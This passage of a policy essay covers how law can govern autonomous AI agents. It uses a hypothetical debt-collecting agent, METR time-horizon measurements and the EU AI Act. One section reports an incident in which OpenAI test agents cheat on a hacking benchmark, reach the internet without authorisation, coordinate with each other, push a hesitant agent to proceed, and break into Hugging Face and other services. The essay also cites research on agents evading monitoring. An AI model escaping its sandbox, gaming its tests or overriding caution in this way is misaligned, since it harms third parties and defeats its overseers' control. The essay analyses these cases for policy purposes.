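The premise is much closer to the truth for offences that depend on a state of mind. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors, with no human checking them. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign up if it makes false statements about the company's products. Under English law it is a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly to win an investment. The company didn't know about any particular statement, so a prosecutor would have to prove recklessness by showing that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. That may be hard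 if the company developed and tested the system with care. If the prosecutor fails, nobody has committed this offence, even though the false statements won investment. The commission considers such gaps possible, not certain, and notes that people already suffer plenty of harm for which nobody is liable.

### Information that never reaches the user

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why warnings from further up the supply chain may never reach the user. A company may keep what it knows confidential for commercial reasons, it may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from a combination of choices that were each harmless.

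The last possibility is the hardest for a rule on use to handle. The developer may have trained its model to be persuasive, which is useful in a sales assistant, and a software company may then have set it up to keep whatever wording brought in the most payments, which is sensible in a billing tool. Neither company would have built anything that makes false threats or have anything to disclose, but the furniture shop would have bought a persuasive system that repeats whatever wording gets customers to pay, including false threats if they work.

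The law can also give firms a reason to stay ignorant. As Reed and colleagues note, a company that barely monitors its agent can plausibly plead ignorance, while a company that monitors it closely creates evidence against itself and acquires a duty to step in. This problem comes from how legislators write some rules, not from autonomy itself, and they can largely remove it by making the test what a company ought to have known. But autonomy makes the problem more serious, because when nobody approves individual actions, monitoring may be the only way to find out about them.

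### Choosing the goal but not the means

People gave each other vague instructions long before there were AI agents, and the common law has ways of dealing with them. Kolt uses the example of someone who asks an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, without saying which platform to use, what to sell, whom to sell it to or how to advertise it. A human agent given the same instruction must interpret it reasonably in light of what the principal wants, and must sometimes go back and ask. If a dispute follows, a court can consider what a reasonable agent would have understood.

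An AI agent owes no such duties. Kolt quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative 2006 summary of American case law, which treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. He therefore uses agency law to think about the problem and doesn't suggest that courts can simply apply it to software. His analysis supports the third premise, with the qualification that the gap between goal and means isn't new. The difference is that an AI agent has no legal duty to fill that gap sensibly.

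The policy writer Anton Leicht goes further in *AI Is Not A Product*. He writes that with ordinary tools, the user is at fault for harm caused by misuse, and the developer is at fault if the product does harm when used as advertised. He expects this division to fail as agents become more autonomous, because an agent will no longer be a direct proxy for any individual. Some agents will go rogue, some will work for many users at once, and some will have instructions too vague for the agent to stand in for anyone.

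The furniture shop's agent is one of the vaguely instructed ones. The manager used it as advertised, and it did what he asked. Rules on use are harder to apply to shared agents, because it may be unclear who chose even the goal, and to rogue agents, because they pursue goals that nobody chose. How much weight to give rogue agents depends on how often they occur, which requires evidence from real systems.

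Leicht goes too far, though, in claiming that we can ascribe less and less responsibility to anyone else as an agent becomes more autonomous. A dog acts on its own rather than as its owner's proxy, yet legislators have still found useful duties to put on owners, such as keeping the dog on a lead. Owners are responsible because they brought the dog into the street and can restrain it. Leicht would prefer policies aimed at the inputs to AI, such as the companies that build models and the computing power they use. He acknowledges that his approach would lead to more scams and make some crimes easier to commit.

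### Learning from a breach

Rules also prevent harm when people learn from others' breaches. If a regulator finds an unlawful threat in one debt collection company's standard letter, it can publish a warning, and other companies can check their own letters. Reed and colleagues doubt that this will work with agents. An agent's response to a situation is hard to predict and may be impossible to reproduce, and the explanation it gives afterwards can be plausible but false. A regulator can therefore establish that a breach happened and still learn little about whether the same service, or a similar one, will repeat it.

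Reed and colleagues also warn of the opposite danger, that agents from different companies may settle on the same strategy without any contact because they run on similar models and learned from overlapping data. In financial markets, this could produce herds that form faster and push prices further than human ones. They are wrong to say that correlated behaviour among humans, by contrast, is always intentional, since people who queue to empty their accounts at a failing bank haven't agreed to cause a bank run. But human herds take time to form, and the people in them can read the news and change their minds at different moments.

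These two worries are in tension. If similar agents do converge on the same strategies, a breach by one is good evidence about the rest. A regulator that caught the furniture shop's agent bluffing about court dates should look at every company that uses the same model, even if the wording differs. When agents are less alike, regulators learn less from a single breach, but fewer agents should fail together.

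Correlated failures further weaken the assumption that each user can prevent the harm. Suppose a woman owes money to five companies, and their agents all conclude that Monday at 8 a.m. is the best time to write. She gets five polite, lawful emails at once every Monday morning. No company has broken the rule, and none of them can see what the others are doing. The Law Commission gives a more serious example, in which two competitors' agents collude on prices without either company's knowledge. A rule applied to one user at a time will tend to miss this sort of harm, although someone who can see all the agents, such as a regulator or the developer of a shared model, might catch it.

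### Somebody decided to deploy it

Deploying an agent is itself a use of AI, and someone has to decide to do it. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting of the taskforce's statement, told an audience that in the real world there is "someone who has decided to deploy AI for the purpose", according to the Law Gazette. In his view, the harm in most real examples comes from the use of AI, or sometimes from the decision not to use it.

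The Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system once flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that it hadn't discriminated, because no human had personally decided to. Reed and colleagues report that the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence and insisted that an organisation takes on responsibility when it deploys such a system and uses its output.

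This objection corrects a narrow reading of the first premise. If the decision to deploy counts, there is nearly always a human decision for a rule to change, and nobody can escape a duty merely by blaming the machine. But a rule aimed at that decision controls the agent's later actions only imprecisely. The furniture shop's manager made one decision, and the agent then sent 1,400 emails. He decided when he knew least about what the agent would do, and his main options were to restrict the agent or not to use it. If he took reasonable precautions and the agent still sent the emails, he complied with any rule that requires only reasonable care. Lavy acknowledged that harm can result even when deployment was reasonable, though he thought the related difficulty of proving causation was more theoretical than real. Legislators could cover such cases by imposing liability without fault, if they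 were willing to accept its drawbacks.

### Somebody decided how much freedom to give it

People choose how much autonomy to give an agent, which the third premise can obscure. The manager could have limited the agent to five approved letters, or required it to ask before it mentioned a court. Reed and colleagues go further and argue that a firm should use technical restrictions to keep an agent within the range of actions the firm expects, rather than rely on policies for reviewing the agent's decisions. Rules can require such restrictions, and this is probably the best answer advocates of use-based regulation have.

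Companies buy agents so that they don't have to make every decision themselves, and each restriction on an agent reduces that benefit. Kolt cites three legal scholars, Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who make the related point that having humans supervise a system built to outperform humans is close to self-defeating. Someone also has to think of each restriction. If the manager bans any mention of courts, the agent might bring up the debtor's credit rating instead. An instruction to obey the law would help, but to follow it the agent would need to know that the shop never sues over small debts, and perhaps nobody wrote that down.

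Restrictions may also fail to hold. Reed and colleagues cite research suggesting that rewarding an agent in training for reaching its goal may encourage it to get around monitoring and guardrails. To the extent that this happens, the manager's choice of autonomy level doesn't reliably limit the agent. Otherwise the objection largely succeeds. Solution autonomy reduces control because someone has chosen to give it up, and a law can address that choice.

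### Firms already answer for their staff

Under vicarious liability, a supermarket usually has to pay if one of its delivery drivers carelessly hits a cyclist, even though head office doesn't steer the van. This is a strong objection to the second premise, since the supermarket knew nothing about the accident and had no chance to prevent it at the time.

English law doesn't treat software the same way. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong, and that in the taskforce's view an AI tool is not a person. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* says an employer can still be liable if an employee uses AI negligently. So the furniture shop might have to answer for the manager's carelessness in setting up the agent, but not for the agent's conduct as it would for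 a clerk's. A legislature could change this with a short statute.

The practical differences would remain. A driver knows the rules of the road and doesn't want to lose her licence, so the law influences both her and her employer. Reed and colleagues add that an agent may confuse correlation with causation, that it may take more or less risk than its user would in ways that are hard to detect, and that nobody can get a reliable account of why it acted. A legislature can make a firm liable for what its agent does, but the firm has fewer ways to respond than it has with staff.

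Some of the law on human agents carries over to AI better. Kolt points to the American rule that a principal is liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. This rule would fit companies that build or deploy AI, although it covers only foreseeable harm. He also quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that if liability depends on how much control a principal exercises, the operator of an AI program can avoid it by exercising none. Legislators who borrow from agency law would therefore need to penalise the failure to supervise.

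Reed and colleagues suggest that, where rules require reasonable care, an agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Firms already accept the risk that an employee might go rogue, and on this view they would accept the same risk with an agent. The standard works well for the content of the furniture shop's emails, because any competent debt collector knows not to bluff about going to court. It works less well for the quantity, because a clerk who bluffed might have written to 40 people before the first complaint came in, whereas the agent had written to 1,400 before anyone arrived at work.

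## How much do AI systems already do without being told?

The furniture shop's agent is imaginary. Evidence about real agents comes partly from tests of how much work a model can finish without help and partly from incidents in which agents did things nobody asked for. The tests produce better numbers, but they measure ability rather than autonomy.

### Tasks measured in human hours

The best-known figures come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the nonprofit updates as it tests new models. A model's time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete half the time, where "length" means how long a human expert needs. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically. For most of them it pays skilled professionals to try the task and averages the times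 of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b is 1, p rises to four in five only when tasks are a quarter as long as the horizon, such as two-hour tasks for a model with an eight-hour horizon.

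"Half the time" can also mislead, because a model may succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could identify the tasks it always completed could trust it fully with those.

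In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. At the faster rate, they grow almost sevenfold in a year.

The growth rate seems more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

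Some doublings are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to compare how long tasks take people with how hard they are for AI. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for the models. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the doubling time stays the same as tasks get longer, each doubling represents more progress than it did on short tasks.

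### Where the measurements run out

METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that the latest models fail. Its June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows the problem. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the horizon was 11.3 hours (about a day and a half of human work) if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) if it counted cheating as success. METR (2026) also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its write-up.

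The cheating is more informative for a legislator than either number. METR chose the goal, but the model sometimes reached it by means METR didn't accept, which is the same problem the furniture shop's manager had.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They remain better at coding than at tasks that need judgement, partly because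 developers can train them by trial and error when a computer can check the answer.

That combination is a problem for rules on how people use AI. A computer can easily check whether overdue accounts have fallen by 20%, but it takes judgement to tell whether an email treats a debtor fairly. An agent that is much better at meeting measurable targets than at judging fairness is likely to hit its target in ways its user would reject.

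### What a time horizon leaves out

The horizon measures a task's difficulty in human hours, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent works alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, which leaves less time for supervision. If an agent does a day's work in two hours, a manager who checks on it after lunch may find the job already finished.

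The tasks also have clearer instructions and measures of success than most jobs do. METR compares the models with a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Agents do worse on messier tasks, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace an experienced accountant for a day.

Most importantly for the law, a horizon measures what a model can do when people leave it alone, not how often they do. Longer horizons make close supervision more time-consuming, because checking each step of a day-long task can take much of the day. To find out how many people have stopped checking, a legislature would need records of approvals and interruptions from the companies that run agents.

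### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an intruder had got into part of its systems, and that the attack "was driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company didn't know which model was responsible, but considered two possibilities: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

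Both were wrong. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted that the agents were its own and that they had escaped from an internal security test. It published a longer account in August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The main model was a research prototype that it had never meant to release. These are the most important dates:

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
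|---|---|---|
| May | During training, agents exchanged messages and reached the internet, although OpenAI had enabled neither | An OpenAI team saw some of this late in the month |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents brought down an internal OpenAI service | Security staff began repairs but didn't understand the wider problem; hacking tests later resumed |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet | OpenAI had just finished rebuilding the service |
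| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and began to contain it |
| 16 July | Agents were by now attacking OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face told the public, without knowing the source |
| 19 July | Agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI had begun to stop the tests | OpenAI made the connection on the 20th, and told Hugging Face and the public by the 21st |

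OpenAI recognised its own role about ten days after the break-in began, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, and almost eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agent had been free for a week before the company noticed. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs.

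The speed of the attack made the delay more serious. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder. A human supervisor alerted on the first morning could still have stopped most of the attack, but a weekly report would have come too late.

Hugging Face bore most of the known harm. The agents got into a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several service credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in outside investigators and inform the police. OpenAI later found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that some of Hugging Face's private test data had ended up in a public dataset. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

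When Hugging Face, the victim, tried to analyse the attack with other companies' leading commercial models, the models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Its staff used an open-weight model instead. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful, although the refusals are little evidence of whether better safeguards at OpenAI would have prevented the attack.

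### What OpenAI had asked for

*OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (Reuters, 2026) and *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) are only partly right to call the agent rogue, because OpenAI's staff had asked for hacking. The test, ExploitGym, requires a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To find the limits of its models' abilities, OpenAI had also made them less likely to refuse and turned off filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

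Nobody had asked the agents to leave the test environment, work together across separate tests, or attack Hugging Face or OpenAI's own network. They did these things mainly to cheat. OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

Much of this is solution autonomy taken to an extreme. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed the marking system would reject it unless they made their method look legitimate. They carried on attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

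According to OpenAI, some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting information and access that might be useful to the group. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Agents were still getting commands, but some came from other agents. No person had chosen the group's aims, which makes it very hard to separate choosing means from choosing goals, a distinction already blurred in Anthropic's simulated company.

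OpenAI's lowered safeguards only partly explain what happened, because the unauthorised messages and internet access began during training in May, weeks before the July test. Still, the lowered safeguards are a good reason not to assume that an ordinary customer's agent would do the same. In another case that OpenAI found while investigating, an agent given the ordinary programming task of recreating a piece of software cheated by obtaining the original and copying it.

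OpenAI's account is the main source for this incident, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in how people understand it. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated separately without payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents communicated through the unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of OpenAI's own investigation, and almost all their data came from a single week. Their work is therefore better evidence of what the agents did that week than of whether OpenAI should have stopped it.

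### An incident without a customer

In this case, OpenAI built the models and ran them, and no other company had deployed them. No customer had typed a request, and Hugging Face, which suffered the harm, wasn't using the system. A law on AI in hiring, lending or schools wouldn't have applied to anyone involved. A rule triggered by putting a product on the market wouldn't have applied either, because the main model wasn't a product.

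Matthew Lavy would presumably reply that someone decided to run the test. That is true, and a legislature could require anyone who uses AI agents in hacking tests to isolate the test and monitor it constantly. This would be use-based regulation, since the rule would apply only when someone used agents this way, and it might even have prevented the July break-in. However, it would not have applied to the warning signs in May unless it also covered training, and a rule that covers both is close to a general safety rule for AI laboratories. Advocates such as Perault want to regulate use so that the law leaves development alone.

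The case therefore clearly shows that rules on customers and deployers are not enough, but it is much weaker evidence against rules on use where there are customers and deployers. Politicians noticed the gap quickly. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that two members of Congress cited the incident when they introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" on 23 July.

### Other incidents that summer

More cases came to light over the following weeks, several of them older than the break-in. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and tested the site for weaknesses as early as 13 May. Neither he nor the other researchers who reviewed the evidence found that the May attempt had succeeded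 or contributed to the July attack. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May event, but the researchers thought the activity went further than OpenAI's report described.

Also in May, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages to programmers (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of the agents' involvement only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, discovered it. Outside researchers have also linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after others had reported them.

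All these cases involve one company's agents. Other developers may have better controls, or they may have looked less carefully or disclosed less. Nobody can calculate a rate from a handful of incidents without knowing how many agents ran over the same months and stayed within their limits. But the incidents do show that agents have harmed outsiders on real systems in ways nobody requested.

### Counting misuse

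Rules on use fit a fraudster who asks a chatbot for a hundred fake invoices much better than they fit the Hugging Face attack. If nearly all harm from AI still came from people like the fraudster, legislators could reasonably start with rules on use. Deliberate misuse probably accounts for most of the harm reported today, given how common fraud is and how few cases like Hugging Face are known. But an exact percentage from an incident database would look more precise than it was.

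The percentage depends heavily on what is counted, even if everyone agrees about the facts. The July attack could count as one incident, misconduct by 700 agents or 17,600 actions, and a fraudster's campaign could count as one incident or a thousand victims. Counting money lost or people hurt would be better, but Hugging Face mainly lost staff time and security, which are hard to compare with a pensioner's stolen savings.

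Some harm, such as the furniture shop's false threats, is also neither deliberate misuse nor the work of an agent that has escaped control. A database with only those two categories would misclassify such cases, yet they may well become the most common kind of harm as companies give agents longer tasks.

AI companies' reports on misuse have a different gap. They help show what criminals and propagandists attempt, but companies compile them by catching customers who break their rules, so the reports leave out what agents do in internal tests.

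Finally, victims often can't tell whether a person is behind an attack. Anyone classifying the Hugging Face break-in between 16 and 21 July would probably have recorded it as deliberate misuse by an unknown attacker. Hugging Face's own two guesses both suggested this, until an investigation inside OpenAI corrected them. At RubyGems, the correct explanation came months later, from outsiders who went looking for it.

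## How does the EU AI Act handle agents?

The EU's AI Act is the largest test so far of a law originally based on intended use. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and based its heaviest duties on what each system was for. The Commission's *AI Act* page still describes the law as rules "regarding specific uses of AI". During the negotiations, legislators added duties that depend on what a model can do. An agent can come under both sets of rules.

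### How a system becomes high-risk

The Act bans nine practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Its next strictest rules cover high-risk systems and start to apply in December 2027. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

One way an AI system can count as high-risk is through product safety law. Some products, such as certain medical devices, must pass an outside inspection before sale, and AI that serves as a safety component in such a product is high-risk. The Commission gives the example of software used in robot-assisted surgery.

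The other is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system is covered only if its provider intends it for one of the specific uses listed in these areas, such as sorting CVs, marking exams or scoring someone's credit. Even then, Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only puts files in order before a person assesses them. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work.

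The provider classifies its own system, and national authorities can check that classification. In most cases nobody has to approve it before the system goes on sale.

An agent's autonomy makes little difference to its risk classification. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's note, explains the Commission's reasoning. Human involvement doesn't affect the classification because it can't change the purpose and area a provider intends a system for. A tool that sends a recruiter a ranked shortlist is therefore in the same class as one that rejects applicants by itself. This stops providers from escaping the rules by adding an employee who approves everything without reading it.

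But an agent can work unsupervised for weeks and still fall outside the high-risk class if its purpose isn't on the list. The furniture shop's agent is probably an example, because Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness but doesn't mention debt collection. If the agent began to judge which debtors could afford instalments, it might become high-risk, and the manager might never find out.

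### Classifying a general office agent

Suppose a company sells an agent for "all your office work", including reading documents, answering email, filling in spreadsheets and booking meetings. If its advertisements show the agent ranking job applicants, the agent is high-risk under the Act. But suppose the company never mentions hiring and promises that the agent can do whatever an office assistant does, which in many offices includes sorting applications.

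The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit it or exclude those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The office agent would therefore be high-risk even if nobody at the company had thought about its use in hiring.

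The company's terms of service could forbid using the agent for hiring, but the Commission would disregard this if the company's examples or marketing effectively promoted that use. Limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials. A provider therefore seems able to keep its agent out of the high-risk class by excluding hiring in all of them. The draft's general principles require consistent wording, but they don't require the provider to block the excluded uses technically.

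Providers have a financial reason to write such exclusions. Research for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost a company with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 for one product in its first year. If that is even roughly right, the guidelines may lead many providers to write careful exclusions, so that few office agents are classified as high-risk.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the date for the final version. The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

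### How often is the class unclear?

The German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 business uses of AI by risk, from marketing to accounting. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) lists 19 as high-risk, 44 as low-risk, one as possibly illegal and 42, or 40%, as unclear. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, while seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. Many difficulties came from undefined terms. For example, appliedAI couldn't tell what counted as a "task" when software allocates tasks to staff.

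Gardhouse and colleagues cite this study to show how hard it can be to tell whether a system's intended purpose falls within a high-risk category. The study is weaker evidence about the current law than their summary suggests, because appliedAI worked from drafts written in 2021 and 2022. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges that the analysis ignored the Article 6(3) exemption. After discussions with European institutions, appliedAI also thought that most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk.

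A newer study, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, applied the final Act to 628 German AI startups and couldn't conclusively classify 69 of them, or 11%. It classified about a quarter of the rest as high-risk, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The 11% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 40% because the new study counted startups rather than uses. It classified each startup by its riskiest use, so one with a clearly high-risk product and five that were hard to classify would count as classified.

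The reasons for the 69 failures matter more for agents than the percentage does. Some startups had published too little information. For others, the risk class depended on where and how a customer would deploy the system. The maker of a general office agent faces this second problem because it has to classify the agent before it has most of its customers.

### Duties on the model underneath

The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) recounts how the EU's governments and its Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's proposal. The chapter's basic duties are to document a model and inform the companies that build on it. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than a set amount of compute. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect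 the models from theft.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out these duties. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign. Signatories with systemic-risk models must assess at least four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

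To assess loss of control, a provider works out scenarios in which the model might escape effective human oversight. It then tests the model with the tools and software it would have as part of an agent, since answers to single questions reveal little about how the model would behave during a week-long task. The provider estimates the possible harm and decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for anything the tests may have missed. If the risk is too high, the provider must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

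This approach suits agents much better than Annex III does because it examines what a model does over a long task, regardless of who set the task or why. Its remedies are less developed. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Code lists the ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk but doesn't discuss emergency stops or oversight procedures for agents. Providers choose the safeguards they consider appropriate. Many familiar safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, were designed for single exchanges and are less useful against an agent that gradually adopts a harmful strategy.

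The Code also covers who inside a company is responsible for risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets a commitment in the Code to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Assigning these responsibilities matters in practice. An OpenAI team, for example, saw some of its agents' unauthorised activity weeks before the company understood the wider problem.

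Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards give them a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators must assume they meet the Act's requirements. The Parliament's researchers make this distinction, while Gardhouse and colleagues write that companies that comply with the Code also enjoy the presumption. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any for general-purpose models.

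### Three companies and one agent

Suppose the software company builds its office agent on another company's systemic-risk model, and this time it advertises the agent for hiring. An accounting firm buys the agent and uses it to rank applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, the duties will be divided like this:

| Company | Role under the Act | What triggers its duties | Examples of its duties | Main enforcer |
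|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of the model | The model's capabilities | Assess loss of control; tell the software company about the model's limitations | The Commission's AI Office |
| Software company | Provider of the system | Hiring is an intended purpose | Manage risks; design the agent so that people can oversee it; register it | A national authority |
| Accounting firm | Deployer | It uses a high-risk system | Follow the instructions; monitor the agent; keep its logs | A national authority |

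Now suppose the software company had excluded hiring in all its materials, but the accounting firm's office manager gives the agent 80 applications to rank anyway. Having made the system high-risk by changing its intended purpose, the accounting firm would become its provider under Article 25. It would take on the duties in the table's middle row for software it didn't build and can't inspect. (A company can also become a provider by putting its own brand on a high-risk system or by substantially modifying one.)

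The original provider must cooperate with the new one, and the July amendment specified what this involves, including technical access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the original provider clearly ruled out high-risk adaptations. So the exclusion that keeps the software company's agent out of the high-risk class will usually also free the company from having to help the accounting firm.

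This arrangement can fairly be defended, since the firm ignored a clear instruction. But a small firm is unlikely to know that typing one request may have given it a manufacturer's duties. It is also unclear whether a single request counts as modifying a system's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### When the agent changes the purpose

Article 25 is harder to apply when nobody asks for the new use. Suppose the office manager tells the agent only to make sure clients' accounts go out on time. The agent finds that two bookkeepers are slow with complicated clients and starts giving them simpler work. Annex III includes AI intended to allocate tasks based on workers' individual behaviour. But the software company didn't intend this use, and the accounting firm didn't request it.

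A regulator could argue that the firm changed the purpose by letting the agent continue, but that argument works only if the firm knew or should have known what was happening. AAIF advises companies to review an agent's class whenever they change its purpose, its tools, its access to data or the people it affects. This is sensible for changes that people make, but here the agent made the change, using tools and data it already had.

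*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., 2026) calls the general problem "runtime behavioural drift", which Reed and colleagues explain as a shift in what an agent does as its interactions accumulate. A technical limit would prevent this particular drift, because an agent without access to individual performance records can't allocate work by them. But someone has to think of the limit first, as with the furniture shop's agent.

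Other companies that shape an agent's behaviour may have no role under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that agents often rely on tools from outside suppliers that are neither model nor system providers. The Act leaves the relationship between these suppliers and the makers of high-risk systems mainly to contracts.

### The Commission's reply

The European Commission maintains that the Act already covers agents. In its FAQ, it reasons that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will usually count as an AI system because it has some kind of interface. On this view, agents don't need their own category, according to Steptoe's *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in April that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by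 EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). The AI Office was still assessing the new risks.

MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports some doubt about whether agents always qualify as AI systems. This seems a minor worry, because the Act defines an AI system mainly as a machine that works out from its input how to produce outputs such as decisions, and any agent built on a language model does that.

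Gardhouse and colleagues agree with the Commission that the Act applies to agents in principle, but object that its requirements don't suit them. Panai and colleagues stress that providers of agents must also comply with other EU laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products.

Other EU laws narrow some of these gaps. The furniture shop's agent may fall outside the high-risk class, but it processes debtors' personal data, so the GDPR applies to it. Unlike Annex III, the GDPR takes autonomy into account. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. But overlapping laws create more work for honest providers, and none of them requires anyone to assess loss of control as the Code does.

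### Accuracy without a right answer

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and consistent. Accuracy can be measured for software that identifies objects in photographs, because people can label the photographs beforehand and count the mistakes. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this software with an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. The agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no correct answer to score it against. Measuring consistency doesn't help much, because it usually means checking whether the accuracy score changes over time.

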